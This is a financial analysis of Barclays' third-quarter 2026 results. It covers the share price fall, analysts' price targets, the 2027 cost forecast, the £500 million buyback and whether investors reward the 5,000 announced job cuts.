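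Some of Barclays' fall was therefore probably unrelated to its own results. Barclays' news would account for about 1.3 percentage points of the 2.3% fall if other British banks fell by 1% on average, and about 0.3 points if they fell by 2%.

Investors also had reason to worry about higher interest rates. Brent crude oil rose 4% to $113.17 a barrel, and figures published the day before had shown British inflation at 3.5% in September, higher than expected. Both made it more likely that the Bank of England would raise rates in November. Higher rates can increase a bank's interest income, but they also make loans harder to repay.

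### What analysts made of the results

Venkatakrishnan said of fixed-income trading, "I am disappointed, and you can be sure this will get my attention," Business Standard reported.

Analysts also began with income and profit. The private bank Berenberg said income was lower than expected and kept its price target at 620p, according to *BERENBERG stuft BARCLAYS auf 'Buy'* (2026). UBS compared pre-tax profit with the consensus and kept its price target at 590p, according to *UBS stuft BARCLAYS auf 'Buy'* (2026).

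Deutsche Bank's analysts called the result weaker before provisions for bad loans, according to *DEUTSCHE BANK RESEARCH stuft BARCLAYS auf 'Buy'* (2026). Profit before provisions is income minus costs, so this remark covers both. It also suggests that low provisions reduced the profit shortfall. Barclays' figures imply an impairment charge of about £480 million, compared with £632 million a year earlier. If analysts had forecast a much higher charge, Barclays' cost-cutting did little to limit the shortfall.

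JPMorgan reacted more strongly, lowering its target from 630p to 580p in response to the results but keeping its "overweight" rating, which advises investors to hold more of a share than they normally would, according to *JPMORGAN stuft BARCLAYS auf 'Overweight'* (2026). *GOLDMAN SACHS stuft BARCLAYS auf 'Buy'* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs raised its target from 680p to 700p. That summary appeared on the day of the results, but Goldman may have written its note beforehand.

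| Analysts' bank | Earlier target | New target | New target compared with 401p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 680p | 700p | +75% |
| Berenberg | 620p | 620p | +55% |
| UBS | 590p | 590p | +47% |
| JPMorgan | 630p | 580p | +45% |
| Deutsche Bank | 570p | 570p | +42% |
| RBC (before the results) | 550p | 525p | +31% |

JPMorgan's 8% cut is too large to reflect one disappointing quarter. The £120 million shortfall in pre-tax profit was worth about £95 million after tax, or less than 0.2% of Barclays' market value. JPMorgan must have either lowered its profit forecasts for later years or decided that each pound of Barclays' profit was worth less. The second is quite possible, because bank shares had fallen that week and the Bank of England was reported to be looking into Barclays' trading.

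Analysts' price targets are only a rough guide to what they thought of the £18.4 billion cost forecast for 2027. If an analyst had expected £18.6 billion and then accepted the bank's figure, their forecast for profit after tax would rise by about £160 million, or 2.4% of the £6.6 billion that Barclays would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. A proportional increase would add about 14p to a 590p target. UBS kept its target at 590p, so it either saw no such improvement or expected lower income to cancel it out. The forecast was probably not a big positive surprise, but it could have been slightly better than some analysts had assumed.

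All six targets are far above the share price, which is less impressive given that analysts at large banks recommend buying shares much more often than selling them. But the analysts also had reasons not to judge Barclays on one quarter of trading. Its full-year *Earnings Call Transcript* reports £5.9 billion of income from the structural hedge in 2025, up £1.2 billion in a year, and that income doesn't depend on traders.

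The gap also reflects how much investors trust the bank's plans. Barclays had tangible equity of about £56 billion, or roughly 409p a share, slightly more than the 401p share price. If the bank earned 14% on that equity every year without growing, investors who wanted a 10% return would value it at 1.4 times the equity, or about 570p a share, which is Deutsche Bank's target. Investors who wanted 12% would pay only about 480p. A price of 401p makes sense if investors want about 12% and doubt that Barclays will reach its 2028 target of more than 14%.

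### How firm the 2027 cost forecast is

Because of that doubt, it matters how far investors can rely on the £18.4 billion. Barclays confirmed its targets for 2026 and 2028 in October, but the £18.4 billion is a forecast for 2027. Barclays could spend more than that and still meet its 2028 target for the cost-to-income ratio if income grew fast enough.

The bank's record is some reason for caution. Costs in 2024 were £0.2 billion higher than the forecasts Cross had accepted early that year, mostly because of motor finance and Tesco Bank. With a similar overshoot in 2027, costs would rise to £18.6 billion instead of falling as forecast. Both items should matter less in 2027, but a large bank can usually expect some unplanned costs.

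Cross's savings figure is firmer in one respect, because "more than £1.1 billion" sets a minimum. But Barclays could exceed it without lowering total costs any further. According to The News International, the stated aim of the job cuts is to "structurally reduce the cost base to generate capacity for investment". Investors therefore had little reason to expect Barclays to keep most of the savings as profit.

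More job cuts seem likely after 2026. Venkatakrishnan said the cuts resulted from several years of investment in technology, "which we'll continue to make", as quoted by Norman. If past investment has allowed Barclays to operate with fewer people, further investment should do the same. His remark does not commit the bank to another 5,000 cuts, and it could use the technology to handle more business with the same staff.

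### The £500 million share buyback

Barclays announced a £500 million share buyback with its results. Companies normally cancel the shares they buy back, so each remaining share represents a slightly larger part of the business. At 401p a share, £500 million would buy about 125 million shares, or 0.9% of the total.

One such buyback makes little difference to earnings per share, but Barclays has carried out many. In the first quarter of 2026, its profit for ordinary shareholders rose by 3.8%, while earnings per share rose by 8.5%. More than half of the growth in earnings per share came from a fall of about 4% in the number of shares over a year.

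Investors had good reason to expect the October buyback. A year earlier, Barclays had said it planned to announce buybacks every quarter, subject to approval from regulators and its board, according to *Q3 2025 Barclays Bank PLC Earnings Call* (2025). It had also announced a £500 million buyback with its first-quarter 2026 results. An expected buyback gives investors little reason to pay more for the shares on the day it is announced.

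| Payments to shareholders, 2024–26 | £bn |
|---|---|
| Announced by July 2026 | 9.0 |
| October buyback | 0.5 |
| Planned final dividend for 2026 | about 1.2 |
| **Total** | **about 10.7** |
| Target | at least 10.0 |

The £500 million buyback also counts towards Barclays' newer target of returning more than £15 billion to shareholders between 2026 and 2028. Buybacks of £500 million a quarter would total £6 billion over the three years, so Barclays would need to return at least another £9 billion through dividends or larger buybacks.

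Barclays may have room for larger share buybacks. A bank's common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio compares its highest-quality capital with its risk-weighted assets, and buybacks reduce it. Barclays forecast a ratio of 13% to 14% for 2026, but according to 杨, analysts expected 14.2%, which would mean slightly more capital than the bank was aiming for.

The buyback and the structural cost actions planned for the second half of 2026 each cost about £500 million. Reducing the number of shares by 0.9% benefits the remaining shareholders about as much as an extra £60 million of annual profit. Barclays expects the cost actions to save around £500 million a year, or about £395 million after tax. On those figures, the cost actions return more than six times as much as the buyback.

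Shareholders receive that return only if Barclays keeps the savings, but it plans to spend most of them. The bank can buy its own shares every quarter, but it can't repeat the restructuring that often because there are only so many posts and offices it can do without.

### Whether investors reward job cuts

Barclays' shares fell on the day it announced 5,000 job cuts, and RYT9 attributes the fall to both the cuts and the profit miss. But market reports often link a price move to whatever a company announced that day, and Barclays announced a lot. The fall therefore may not contradict the common view that job cuts raise share prices because lower costs mean higher profits.

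The table shows estimates of how large each effect could have been, assuming that investors keep valuing Barclays at about eight times its lasting annual earnings and that the bank pays 21% tax.

| What investors might have concluded | Change in annual profit after tax | Change in share price |
|---|---|---|
| The £120m profit shortfall will recur every quarter | −£380m | −5.7% |
| Costs will be £0.1bn lower than they had expected, permanently | +£80m | +1.2% |
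| Barclays will keep the whole £1.1bn of savings, which they had not expected | +£870m | +13% |

A lasting shortfall in bond trading would have justified a fall of almost 6% in Barclays' shares. If investors expected only about two-fifths of the shortfall to recur, that would explain the whole 2.3% fall that day, with no reaction to the job cuts. Alternatively, the cost news may have added 1% and the trading news may have taken away more than 3%.

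The last row is a more useful test because the shares should have risen sharply, despite the trading shortfall, if investors had just learned about £1.1 billion of savings and expected to receive them as profit. The shares fell, so investors either already knew about most of the savings or expected Barclays to spend them. Both explanations are plausible, since the bank had announced the extra restructuring in July and says it wants the money for investment.

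A fall of 2.3% is also ordinary for these shares.

| Day | Main news | Barclays shares |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter results, 2025 | Higher income, new buyback | Rose |
| First-quarter results, 2026 | Profit just below forecasts, £500m buyback | −3.0% |
| Half-year results, July 2026 | Profit above forecasts, higher costs | Held back by costs, according to AJ Bell |
| 19 October 2026 | Reported Bank of England inquiry | −3.5% |
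| Third-quarter results, 2026 | Profit below forecasts, 5,000 job cuts, £500m buyback | −2.3% |

The shares fell further on first-quarter results, which were almost exactly as expected and came months before Barclays announced its extra restructuring. July is a better guide to what investors thought of that plan, because profit beat forecasts and a trading shortfall could not have hidden a favourable reaction. In its headline, AJ Bell said higher costs were holding the shares back. That suggests investors paid more attention to the immediate expense than to the later savings, although the higher costs also included more pay for investment bankers.

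Minute-by-minute share prices could separate investors' response to the cuts from their response to the trading results. Barclays published its results before the London market opened, so the opening price already reflected the profit miss. Cross gave the £1.1 billion figure later, on the results call. If trading had begun by then, the prices would show whether Barclays shares moved when she gave it, especially when compared with Lloyds and NatWest shares, which the figure should not have affected.

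Analysts' forecasts from before and after the results would help more. If analysts lowered their 2027 cost forecasts by £200 million and their income forecasts by £400 million, the bad news about trading outweighed the good news about costs. Unlike a price target, forecasts for each line would also show whether analysts believed the £18.4 billion figure.

Even then, Barclays would be only one case. A proper test of the general claim would take several hundred job-cut announcements, leave out those made on the same day as results, and compare each company's shares with others in its industry. It would also need to separate companies that cut jobs because business was bad from those, like Barclays, that could afford the severance because business had been good. Bloomberg's November report of about 200 possible job cuts in the Investment Bank came on a day without results, but a researcher could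 learn very little from it. Even if each post cost £500,000 a year, the savings would justify a rise of only about 1%, and Barclays shares can move by more than that on an ordinary day.
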